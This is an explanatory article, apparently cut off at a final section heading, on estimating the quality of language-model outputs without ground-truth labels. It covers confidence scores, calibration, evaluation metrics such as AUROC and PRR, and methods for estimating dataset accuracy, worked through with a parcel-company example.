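# Estimating the quality of language-model outputs without ground-truth labels

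## What does it mean to measure an output's quality without labels?

Label-free quality estimation means scoring a language model's output without a ground-truth label, which is a correct answer or trusted human verdict to compare the output against. Labels take time and often expertise to produce, so most outputs in everyday use never receive one. A system can still compute a score from the prompt, the output and anything else the model or a second model produces.

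Suppose a parcel company has run 10,000 customer messages through a model overnight. Nobody has checked the outputs, the staff have time to check perhaps 1,000, and the company must decide which of the rest to use. Some outputs are fixed labels that classify a message as "lost", "damaged", "late" or "other", so it is easy to tell whether two of them match. Others are short free-form answers, such as "the Leeds depot" in reply to a question about where the parcel went missing. These are harder to compare, because "our warehouse in Leeds" is worded differently but may well mean the same place. The remaining outputs are long texts, letters of several paragraphs that promise a refund, give a date and explain what happened. A letter can be partly correct, for example if it has the right refund but the wrong date.

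One way to handle unlabeled outputs is to gate them by score. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) describes this kind of system, which acts on every answer whose score clears a threshold and sends the rest to a person. How well that works depends on what the score measures.

### Quality, uncertainty and confidence

An output's quality is the property that a label would have recorded. In research, this is nearly always correctness. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveys 159 papers, of which 146 test their scores against correctness. Eleven look at grounding, which is whether the supplied documents support the output. Grounding may be more useful to know for the parcel company's letters.

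Uncertainty is the spread of the answers that a model might give to one prompt. Confidence is a score for one particular answer, meant as the chance that it is correct. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) writes uncertainty as U(x), which depends only on the prompt x, and confidence as C(x, s), which also depends on the answer s. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports that much of the field ignores this difference, and the survey mostly does the same for simplicity. The difference matters when a model gives several answers to the same prompt, because a single uncertainty score cannot separate the good answers from the bad. Lin and colleagues drew 20 answers per question and found that measures that scored each answer separately usually predicted its correctness better than measures that gave one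 score per question.

Scoring one output also differs from estimating the quality of a whole batch. Suppose the company learned that 8,000 of its 10,000 outputs are right. It could decide whether to keep the model, but it wouldn't know which 2,000 outputs to remove. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same distinction between knowing the average error rate and knowing which answers are wrong. Estimating the average without labels is a separate problem with its own methods.

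### Token probabilities, samples and entropy

At each step a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | x, s₁) × p(s₃ | x, s₁, s₂) × …

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, its probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. This product is the simplest confidence score. It measures how likely the model is to produce that wording, and it is calculated without checking whether the answer is true.

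Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same answer. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so repeated runs can give different answers, and each of these is a sample. Suppose ten samples for "What is the capital of Australia?" come out as Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. The vote share, the fraction that gave the most common answer, is 0.7. Entropy puts a number on the whole spread:

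H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

Suppose a model answers a prompt ten times, naming one city seven times, a second city twice and a third once. The prompt's uncertainty, measured as the entropy of these answers, is 0.80. It would be zero if all ten samples agreed, and 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) if the three cities were equally common. Confidence is measured for each answer separately, and here it is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a prompt can have low uncertainty even when the answer given has low confidence. This happens more often with generated text than with classification, because the output is often a random draw and may be one of the rare answers.

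Temperature is a setting that controls how evenly probability is spread across the possible tokens. If each city were a single token with the probabilities above, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would square each probability and rescale the results to sum to one, giving 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The entropy would drop from 0.80 to 0.35 even though the model itself had not changed, so entropies are comparable only at the same temperature. At temperature zero all the samples are identical, and Lin and colleagues warn that measures built on sampling then give degenerate results.

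### Testing a score with labels

A label-free measure needs no labels when it is used, but testing whether it works requires them once. A researcher has the model answer questions with known answers, scores its responses without the labels, and then uses the labels to check whether right answers scored higher than wrong ones. Published tests of this kind have their own faults. The six answers below are invented and listed from most to least confident.

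| Answer | Correct? | Confidence | Accuracy if the system keeps this answer and all above it | Rescaled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| B | yes | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| C | no | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| D | yes | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| E | no | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| F | no | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score (equivalently, a lower confidence) than a random right one. Three right and three wrong answers make nine right-wrong pairs. One pair is in the wrong order (C is ranked above D), so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

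The accuracy-rejection curve shows how accuracy changes as the system rejects its least confident answers. The fourth column, read from bottom to top, gives this curve. Accuracy starts at 0.50 with every answer kept, rises to 0.60 and then 0.75, dips to 0.67 when the correct answer D is rejected, and is 1.00 after that. On real trivia questions, Lin and colleagues raised the accuracy of the 2023 model LLaMA from 62% to around 90% by keeping only the half of its answers with the better scores.

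The prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, compares that curve with two others. Random rejection leaves accuracy at 0.50 on average. An oracle that throws out the wrong answers first would give 0.50, 0.60, 0.75 and then 1.00 three times. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, give the formula:

PRR = (area for the score − area for random) / (area for the oracle − area for random)

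If we take the area to be the average height of the six points, the PRR is (0.753 − 0.5) / (0.808 − 0.5), or 0.82. A PRR of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. Unlike AUROC, which needs a yes-or-no judgment of each output, PRR also works when quality is a matter of degree, as in translation. But PRR depends on where the curve is cut off. Hardly anyone would reject nearly every output, so studies cut the curve short. Goloburda and colleagues stop at 75% rejected, and *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) stops at 50%. Stopping at 50% lowers the PRR of the six answers from 0.82 to 0.61, even though the score itself hasn't changed.

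Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. For example, four in five answers scored 0.8 should be right. A single answer cannot show this because it is either right or wrong. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbabilityBench* that real data offer only one label per input, so researchers have to check calibration over groups. The expected calibration error sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses ten groups of equal size, but six answers are only enough for two. Answers A to C have a mean confidence of 0.96 and an accuracy of 0.67, a gap of 0.29. Answers D to F have a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.33, a gap of 0.57. The calibration error is therefore 0.43, which is very high.

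### Good ranking, bad calibration

The score puts eight out of nine pairs in the right order, but its average confidence is 0.93 on a set of answers of which half are wrong. This overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. The last column of the table stretches the scores over a lower range without changing their order. The two groups now average 0.67 and 0.33, the calibration error is nearly zero, and AUROC is still 0.89. The correction requires labels, however. The mapping in the table is fitted to the same six answers it rescales, whereas a working system would fit it on a separate labeled set, as *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) does.

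A score that is calibrated but doesn't rank the answers can't be repaired this way. Giving all six answers a score of 0.5 would produce a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, and any order-preserving mapping would leave the answers tied.

Alves and Vermeersch found both poor calibration and poor ranking in one experiment, on 10,705 answers from a model with two billion parameters. Their best score came from a small classifier that uses the model's internal state. It needed marked answers for training, but none to score a new answer, and it had an AUROC of 0.88 with a calibration error of 0.22. When the model stated its own confidence, the calibration error was only 0.07, but the ranking was close to chance. The stated scores took just eight distinct values, which limits the choice of threshold. The classifier is therefore the better choice for a company that uses a score to gate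 answers. The exact figures may not carry over, because the experiment used one small model and about 98% of the questions came from a single reading-comprehension dataset. *Know When You're Wrong* also reports strong ranking with poor calibration across several model families. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which put 200 questions to 15 models, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

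Yona and colleagues find AUROC values of 0.70 to 0.85 in the literature on factual questions. In their simulation, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers at an AUROC of 0.71 and about 28% at 0.85. The loss fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. If 7,500 of the parcel company's outputs were right, an AUROC of 0.71 would mean holding back about 3,900 of them, but the staff can check only 1,000.

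### Why the answers spread

A wide spread over possible answers can mean that the model lacks knowledge it could gain from more training data (epistemic uncertainty), or that the prompt leaves the answer open no matter how much data the model has seen (aleatoric uncertainty). Shorinwa and colleagues illustrate the first with the seventh decimal of the square root of 2, which a model can get wrong but could learn, and the second with tomorrow's temperature, which nobody can know for certain. Aleatoric uncertainty also limits how accurate a model can be. In one of the simulated cases that Dai and colleagues built with exactly known probabilities, a company has a 12.3% chance of default. The best possible forecast is "no default", and it will be wrong 12.3% of the time.

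With text, the question itself is often ambiguous. "What is the capital of this country?" has no answer until somebody names the country. Goloburda and colleagues distinguish such questions from clear ones with several good answers, such as a request to name an animal that lives in the desert. The system should ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question, but it can give any of the good answers to a clear one. If the model lacks the knowledge to answer, the system should abstain or look the answer up.

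A single score doesn't show which case applies. Goloburda and colleagues wrote 539 questions of each type and ran 16 scoring methods on five models. Every method did worse when something other than missing knowledge affected the uncertainty. Having several good answers raises the measured uncertainty. If ten desert animals are equally good answers, each gets a probability of about 0.1, regardless of the model's knowledge of deserts. Ambiguous questions lower it, because the models rarely responded with a clarifying question and instead answered one interpretation, often consistently. The method that prompts a model for its confidence in a second step had a PRR of 0.61 on questions with one clear answer, 0.26 on questions with several good ones, and 0.42 on a mix of clear and ambiguous questions.

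### The evidence available without labels

The model's own token probabilities are the easiest evidence to get, since the model computes them as it generates the answer, although commercial APIs may not return them. Their usefulness can depend on which tokens are averaged. Alves and Vermeersch got an AUROC of 0.80 by averaging log-probabilities over the answer alone, but 0.64 when they included the surrounding formatting and explanation.

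Measuring agreement among samples requires only their text, so it works on any model that will answer the same prompt repeatedly. The computation grows with the number of samples, though Lin and colleagues saw a large benefit with just three. This agreement reflects what the model learned in training, so it can miss errors that came from the training text. Checking agreement with other models adds outside evidence. Vashurin and colleagues describe ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models, as a very strong baseline in classification, but they require storing and running every model.

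Internal states are the numbers a model computes on the way to its next token. Only people with access to the model itself can read them, and interpreting them usually requires a classifier trained on labeled answers. They add a little information beyond sampled answers and token probabilities. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a seven-billion-parameter model answered trivia questions correctly. Using the meanings of sampled answers, the classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.871. Token probabilities raised it to 0.884, and internal states raised it to 0.908.

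The last source is a judge model, a language model that grades the output. The judge may be a different model from the one that produced the output, or the same model in a second call, and its biases affect its grades.

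## How is confidence measured when the answer is one of a fixed set?

Confidence is easiest to measure when the model has to choose from a fixed set of answers. The parcel company's model can classify a message only as "lost", "damaged", "late" or "other", so its probabilities for these four labels add up to one.

### Maximum probability, margin and entropy

Suppose there are K options with probabilities p₁ to p_K, and write p₍₁₎ for the largest of these and p₍₂₎ for the second largest. The three standard scores are:

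maximum probability = p₍₁₎

margin = p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K)

Suppose a customer writes that a parcel never arrived and that the tracking page mentions a torn box. The model gives "lost" 0.60, "damaged" 0.25, "late" 0.10 and "other" 0.05. The maximum probability is 0.60, the margin is 0.35, and the entropy is 0.306 + 0.347 + 0.230 + 0.150, or 1.03. Dividing the entropy by its maximum for four options (ln 4, or 1.39) gives 0.75, which can be compared across questions with different numbers of options.

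The three scores can disagree. If a second message gets 0.60, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.01, its maximum probability is the same as before. Its margin is smaller (0.22), which suggests more doubt, but its entropy is lower (0.77), which suggests less. Maximum probability is the natural choice for deciding whether to accept the answer because, if the probabilities are calibrated, it equals the chance that the answer is right. The other two scores depend on how the remaining 0.40 is spread. This is useful to a person checking the second message because they have only two plausible labels to consider. With just two options, all three scores rank the answers identically.

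### Getting the probabilities

To get these numbers, a program asks the model for a single letter and reads the probabilities of the next token. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, keep only the probabilities of tokens that name an option and divide each by their total. If A, B, C and D have 0.48, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.04, the other 0.20 belongs to tokens that aren't options, and dividing by 0.80 gives the figures for the first message. A large remainder means the model was likely to write something else, such as the start of a sentence. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites earlier work that compared first-token probabilities with the answers models wrote out. When the two disagreed, the written answers changed less when the options were reordered.

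If a service returns only text, the program can use the vote share in place of the maximum probability. With ten samples, a vote share of 0.6 has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 0.15. A hundred samples would reduce the standard error to about 0.05 but cost ten times as much.

Some models hardly vary their answers. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, was completely certain on about 90% of questions, while some other models were on only 20% to 30%. Entropy can't rank the answers Gemma was certain of because it is zero for all of them, and some may be wrong answers that the model repeats every time. An entropy threshold chosen for one model may also be useless for another.

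### Asking the model for its confidence

A model can also state its confidence as a percentage. Michael and colleagues had 11 models do this on six sets of questions, most of them multiple choice. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence varied less than their accuracy did. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and stated the chance that the guess was close. The researchers checked these percentages against official life tables. On average, the models stated a 34.2% chance of being within one year, when the true figure was 9.6%, and an 80.5% chance of being within 20 years, when the true figure was 92.0%.

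Stated confidence also seems to reflect partly how ready a model is to give its answer rather than abstain. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and, in a separate step, decide whether to give that answer to a user or abstain. For four models that answered without reasoning first, the stated ratings had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.68 for correctness, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the option probabilities. The ratings were usually better at predicting whether the model would abstain. After Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that the option probabilities could account for, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but was no better than chance at predicting correctness (0.49).

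P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues tested in 2022, avoids written percentages. The program shows the model the question and its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and compares the probabilities of the two words:

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

If "True" has a probability of 0.45 and "False" has 0.15, P(True) is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. P(True) gives a finer scale than stated percentages, which models tend to round to multiples of five, but it requires access to token probabilities. The scores for different options don't have to add up to one, so a model can rate both "lost" and "damaged" as probably true.

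In a related test, Nguyen (2026), *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, asked three small models, before they answered, whether they were confident that they could answer correctly. The probability of "yes" had AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.64, even with some help from retrieved text, while the average log-probability of the answer's tokens had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.71. Because the models had no answer to inspect yet, this comparison doesn't test P(True) itself.

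### Eighty models on one benchmark

In the largest comparison here, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, most with ten options. Each model wrote a short explanation, an option letter and a percentage, and was told to hedge its wording if unsure. The researchers computed three confidence scores from this response. The first, the token score, is the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response, not just the option letter. The second is the stated percentage. For the third, a judge model read the response and turned hedges such as "probably" into a number.

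Each cell below gives the expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better, and then AUROC.

| Model | Accuracy | Token score | Stated percentage | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.074 / 0.684 | 0.176 / 0.748 | 0.166 / 0.748 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.915 | 0.219 / 0.640 | 0.075 / 0.578 | 0.064 / 0.601 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.587 | 0.363 / 0.572 | 0.320 / 0.712 | 0.299 / 0.732 |
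| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 0.840 | 0.072 / 0.785 | 0.073 / 0.764 | 0.068 / 0.765 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.248 | 0.579 / 0.570 | 0.663 / 0.526 | 0.356 / 0.763 |

GPT-4.1's token score is the best calibrated of its three scores and the worst at ranking. Phi-4-reasoning is well calibrated on the last two scores but ranks poorly on both. Because it is right 91.5% of the time, it could get a low calibration error by being about 90% confident in every answer. Tao and colleagues found almost no correlation between calibration and ranking for the hedging score across the 80 models.

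Hedging did best on average, by roughly 10% on both measures, though some of that advantage has little to do with hedging. The smallest models often failed to follow the instructions, and the judge gave these responses low confidence. Most of them were wrong, which is how Qwen3-0.6B got an AUROC of 0.763. The researchers also dropped 17% of responses on average because they couldn't extract an answer or a score.

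Sampling did even better on the larger models. For Qwen3-32B, the share of ten extra samples that matched the original answer had an AUROC of 0.817, while the best score from a single response reached 0.705.

### Reasoning and knowledge

Tao and colleagues also report that the scores work better on reasoning subjects than on knowledge subjects, with AUROC more than 10% higher on average. Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues seem to have found the opposite on the same benchmark in *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* (2025), where they used entropy at the answer token to predict errors. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the AUROC was 0.73 in biology but only 0.55 in mathematics. They conclude that entropy mainly detects missing knowledge.

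Much of the conflict comes from how the two papers classify biology. Sychev and colleagues treat it as a knowledge subject, but Tao and colleagues group it with mathematics, physics and health as reasoning, and count law, philosophy, history and psychology as knowledge. When Sychev and colleagues' results are regrouped this way, Phi-4 averages 0.63 on the reasoning subjects and 0.59 on the knowledge subjects, and Qwen 72B averages 0.77 and 0.72. The results for three of their four models then match Tao and colleagues' finding, although the gap for Phi-4 nearly disappears if biology is left out.

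Sychev and colleagues look only at an answer of one or two tokens, whereas Tao and colleagues score a response that includes an explanation. A mistake in a calculation may leave traces in the explanation that aren't visible in the final number.

Whether a question needs reasoning also makes less difference to AUROC than the biology and mathematics figures suggest. Sychev and colleagues had a judge model mark which questions need complex reasoning. Phi-4's AUROC was 0.56 on those questions and 0.59 on the rest, a much smaller gap than the one between biology and mathematics. A company should therefore test a score on its own kind of question rather than rely on whether the questions are labelled as needing reasoning.

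### How order, labels and training distort the scores

Models often assign more probability to certain option letters, regardless of what the options are. Suppose a model gives the letter A a weight of 0.4 and the other three 0.2 each, multiplies these weights by its probabilities for the contents, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With "lost" under A, its confidence in "lost" for the first message rises from 0.60 to 0.75. With "damaged" under A and "lost" under D, that confidence falls to 0.48.

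PriDe, a method described in *Bits or permutations?*, estimates these weights by reordering the options on a small number of questions, then removes them from later predictions. It needs no ground-truth labels, but it does need option probabilities. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, points out that hosted services rarely provide these probabilities, so the alternative is to ask each question with the options in several orders and combine the answers. It also describes the preference as tied to the label tokens and specific to each model, so a correction for one model may not suit another.

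Labels that are words cause similar problems. "Lost" and "lost" can be separate tokens that split the probability of one answer, and the probability of a label with several tokens is a product of several probabilities, so it tends to be smaller than that of a one-token label. Single-letter labels avoid both problems but bring back the bias toward certain letters.

Preference training, which rewards a model for responses that people like, can also distort confidence. Before it, a model learns to match its probabilities to how often each token follows the preceding text. The new reward doesn't require this match, and Michael and colleagues suggest that people may prefer answers that sound sure. Tao and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models before and after post-training, which includes preference training and practice in following instructions. The calibration error of the token score rose for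 all six models, for example from 0.435 to 0.539 for the 1.7-billion-parameter one, although they write that post-training improved all three scores. The token score's ranking improved for five of the six models, and the stated percentages became better calibrated for all six.

### Temperature scaling and conformal prediction

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence with a single number, T, fitted on a small set of labeled questions. It raises every option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales:

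new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + … + p_K^(1/T))

Temperature scaling adjusts recorded probabilities in the same way that changing the sampling temperature would. With T = 4, the probabilities 0.97, 0.02, 0.007 and 0.003 become 0.52, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.12. The most probable option always stays the same. When there are more than two options, the ranking of questions by confidence can change slightly, because the highest rescaled probability also depends on how the remaining probability was divided among the other options.

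Kumaran fitted temperatures between 3.4 and 7.8 for the four models that answered without reasoning, which means their raw probabilities were far too extreme. After scaling, their calibration errors were between 0.019 and 0.071. The right temperature depended on the questions as well as the model, and for Gemma 4 31B it was 7.8 on trivia and 4.5 on MMLU-Pro. A company whose messages change would therefore need new labels to refit the temperature.

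Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of one label with a confidence score. Suppose the company labels 99 messages and wants sets that contain the correct label 90% of the time. For each message, it computes one minus the probability the model gave the correct label. It sorts these 99 values from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If the 90th value is 0.82, the set for a new message includes every label with a probability of at least 0.18. The first message, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, gets a set containing "lost" and "damaged". The company could act on messages with only one label in the set and send the others to its staff.

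The 90% guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though poor probabilities lead to larger and less useful sets. It requires new messages to come from the same mix as the labeled ones, so it might fail at Christmas if the labeled messages came from summer. The 90% is an average over all messages and over possible choices of the 99 labeled messages. For any particular 99, coverage will usually be between about 84% and 96%. The guarantee also doesn't mean that 90% of the single-label sets are right, which is what the company would most like to know.

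### Models that reason before answering

The probability of the final letter is less informative when a model reasons first. If the model has already written that the answer must be C, the next letter is almost certain to be C whether or not the reasoning was sound. Kumaran tried to avoid this by cutting the reasoning off at 95% of its length and asking for the current answer. This cutoff was too early on a set of hard expert questions, where the AUROC was about 0.52, and waiting until the end raised it only to 0.58. Stated confidence ranked answers better than token-based scores in four of seven comparisons on reasoning models.

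Using the whole chain of reasoning may improve calibration. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found lower calibration errors on mathematics questions when it combined the probabilities of all the tokens than when it used only those of the answer, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. However, token scores can be only weakly related to correctness. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), the scores at the first step of reasoning were above 0.8 for both right and wrong answers, and their rank correlation with correctness was only 0.17.

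The point at which the program asks for confidence also matters. Before reasoning, a model can estimate the chance that it can solve a question. *CALIBER* (2026) separates this from the chance that the answer the model reached is right. The first could help the company decide which messages to send to a stronger model, and the second could help it decide which answers to accept.

Reasoning models seem to be better calibrated. The improvement that Tao and colleagues report comes partly from higher accuracy, since a model that is always 90% confident becomes better calibrated by being right more often. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 0.587 to 0.840 with reasoning. But Michael and colleagues found a similar gain in calibration on their life-expectancy questions, where accuracy hardly differed. The reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others. Reasoning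 may also reduce the effect of option order. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models up to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, describes models that reason at length as almost unaffected by it.

Developers can also train a model to report its confidence after reasoning. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), most wrong answers had low confidence after this training, and wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7 became more than ten times rarer.

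How accurately newer models report probabilities still depends on the task. Dai and colleagues asked 16 models for the probabilities of yes-or-no outcomes and compared their answers with the exact probabilities. Given 25 labeled examples, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest in simulated peer review and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in credit risk. More examples didn't always help. In peer review, the error of a related model, GPT-5.6 Luna, roughly doubled when the number of examples rose from zero to 50.

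## Can accuracy on a whole unlabelled dataset be estimated?

A program can estimate a model's accuracy on a dataset without any labels from it, but every method relies on an assumption that we can't fully check using the unlabeled data.

The alternative to these methods is to check a random sample. If 80% of the parcel company's outputs are right, 400 random checks give an estimate with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or two percentage points, however large the batch is. Label-free estimates are therefore most useful when a few hundred checks cost too much, for example because each one needs a specialist or the mix of messages changes every week.

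### Average confidence

The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence in its chosen answers. It equals accuracy exactly when overconfidence on some answers cancels underconfidence on others. Perfect calibration on the dataset guarantees that the two are equal but isn't necessary. Suppose half the answers have a confidence of 90% and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 60% and are right 70% of the time. Neither half is calibrated, yet the average confidence and the accuracy are both 75%.

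Calibration on one dataset often doesn't carry over to another. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, using classifiers trained on one dataset and run on another. For Amazon reviews, average confidence differed from the true accuracy by 8.0 points, or 2.4 after temperature scaling on the original data. For online comments, the error was 16.8 points before scaling and 11.0 after.

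### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence, counts the answers that score above a confidence threshold instead of averaging all the scores. Suppose the company has labels for 1,000 messages from the summer, and the model got 820 of them right. The program ranks these messages from highest to lowest confidence and sets the threshold just below the 820th, say at 0.71, so that 82% of the answers score above it, the same as the model's accuracy. If 7,400 of 10,000 unlabelled messages at Christmas score above 0.71, the estimated accuracy is 74%.

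Some answers above the threshold will be wrong, and some below it will be right. The estimate is exact when these two groups are the same size. The threshold ensures this for the summer messages, and the method assumes it also holds for the Christmas ones. Overconfidence doesn't affect the estimate if it distorts the scores in the same way on both datasets, because the threshold moves with the scores.

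With negative entropy as the score, the error on Amazon reviews fell to 1.6 points. The method did much worse when the new data contained kinds of things missing from the old data. In four tests where an image classifier was given unfamiliar types of object within familiar categories, the method was off by 6.6 to 18.3 points, compared with 21.6 to 29.9 for average confidence.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every kind of change. Suppose the company redefines "late" as five days overdue instead of three. The messages and the model's probabilities stay the same, so any label-free estimate does too, but the accuracy changes. More unlabeled data wouldn't help. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) proves that an evaluator needs a minimum number of labeled examples no matter how many unlabeled ones it has. In the proof, two possible sets of correct answers match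 on every labeled example and lead to the same trained model, so the evaluator can't tell from the model's outputs which set is the true one.

### Agreement-on-the-line

A second approach compares several models. The agreement of two models is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer, which needs no labels. Earlier research had found that when many models are tested on an old and a new dataset, their two accuracies often fall along a straight line:

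Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, stretches out proportions near 0 and 1. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that the agreements between pairs of models fall along nearly the same line as the accuracies. When the accuracies didn't form a line, the agreements didn't either.

The program first measures how often each pair of models agrees on the old data and on the new data, and fits a and b to these agreement rates. It then puts each model's accuracy on the old, labelled data into the formula. For example, suppose a is 0.8, b is −0.2, and a model's old accuracy is 90%, which converts to 1.28. The formula gives 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.2 = 0.82, which converts back to a new accuracy of about 80%.

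The advantage of this method is that you can tell when its estimate is unreliable, because the agreements are scattered instead of lying along a line. Baek and colleagues found errors of 0.3 to 3.9 points on eight image datasets where the line held, and about 5 points on two where it didn't. Nobody has fully explained why the two lines match, and they don't match for older kinds of classifier, such as random forests.

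Both methods avoid the need for labels only on the new dataset. Average thresholded confidence still needs labels from another dataset to set its threshold, and agreement-on-the-line needs them to measure the models' accuracies on the old dataset.

### Results for language models

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) applies these methods to GPT, OPT and Llama models that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on one task. In four of the tests below, models trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages answer questions about passages from other sources. In the fifth, the models decide how two sentences are related, for example whether one follows from the other. Each figure is the average error as a percentage of the true score.

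| New data | Agreement-on-the-line | Average thresholded confidence | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 3.6 | 19.1 | 30.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 3.6 | 24.4 | 34.9 |
| New York Times articles | 1.6 | 4.0 | 26.0 |
| New Wikipedia articles | 6.3 | 5.2 | 26.0 |
| Sentence pairs | 2.9 | 6.3 | 3.8 |

Agreement-on-the-line did best on four of the five. But it works only if the models differ enough from one another. The error on Amazon reviews was 6.3% when the researchers made several versions of one model by starting its final layer from different random values, and 16.2% when they trained each version on a different part of the data instead. The method was also unreliable for models used without fine-tuning, which is how most people now use language models. The researchers left long texts for later work.

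*Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (2023) covers models that are only prompted. It trains a second, small model on many labeled datasets to predict a language model's accuracy from the language model's confidence scores. For a 13-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions, the predicted accuracy was off by an average of 3.9 points with 200 unlabeled questions and 2.6 points with 1,000. If the true accuracy was near 50%, checking about 240 random answers would have been as precise as the prediction from 1,000 unlabeled questions.

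Sometimes a ranking is enough, for example if the company only wants to know which type of message its model handles worst. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) predicts which answers are wrong, counts them for each dataset, and ranks the datasets by that count. The ranking can be right even if every estimate is ten points too high.

### Accuracy from agreement alone

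With three or more models, a program can estimate accuracy without labels from any dataset, provided their errors are independent. Suppose three classifiers sort messages into "lost" and "late", half the messages belong to each, and each classifier is equally accurate on both. With only two labels, two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, then

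agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Now let e = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. The equation becomes

2 × agreement − 1 = e₁ × e₂

The three pairs give three such equations for three unknowns. Suppose the first and second classifiers agree on 74% of messages, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that contain e₁ and dividing by the third leaves e₁ squared:

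e₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8

The same calculation gives e₂ = 0.6 and e₃ = 0.4, so the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

If the first two classifiers tend to fail on the same messages, the method's estimates are wrong. With independent errors, they would both be wrong on 2% of messages. If they are instead both wrong on 8%, with their accuracies unchanged, their agreement rises to 0.86 and the method gives accuracies of about 0.99, 0.87 and 0.66. It estimates the first classifier's error rate as 1% when it is really 10%, and it underestimates the third classifier's accuracy even though that classifier's predictions are unchanged.

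The three agreements don't reveal this mistake, because three equations can nearly always be solved for three unknowns. A fourth classifier would give six agreements for four unknowns, and if a single pair shared errors, usually no solution would fit all six. A misconception common to all four could still go unnoticed. If they all label a message "late" when the correct label under the company's rules is "lost", they agree just as they would if "late" were correct.

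### Dawid and Skene's method

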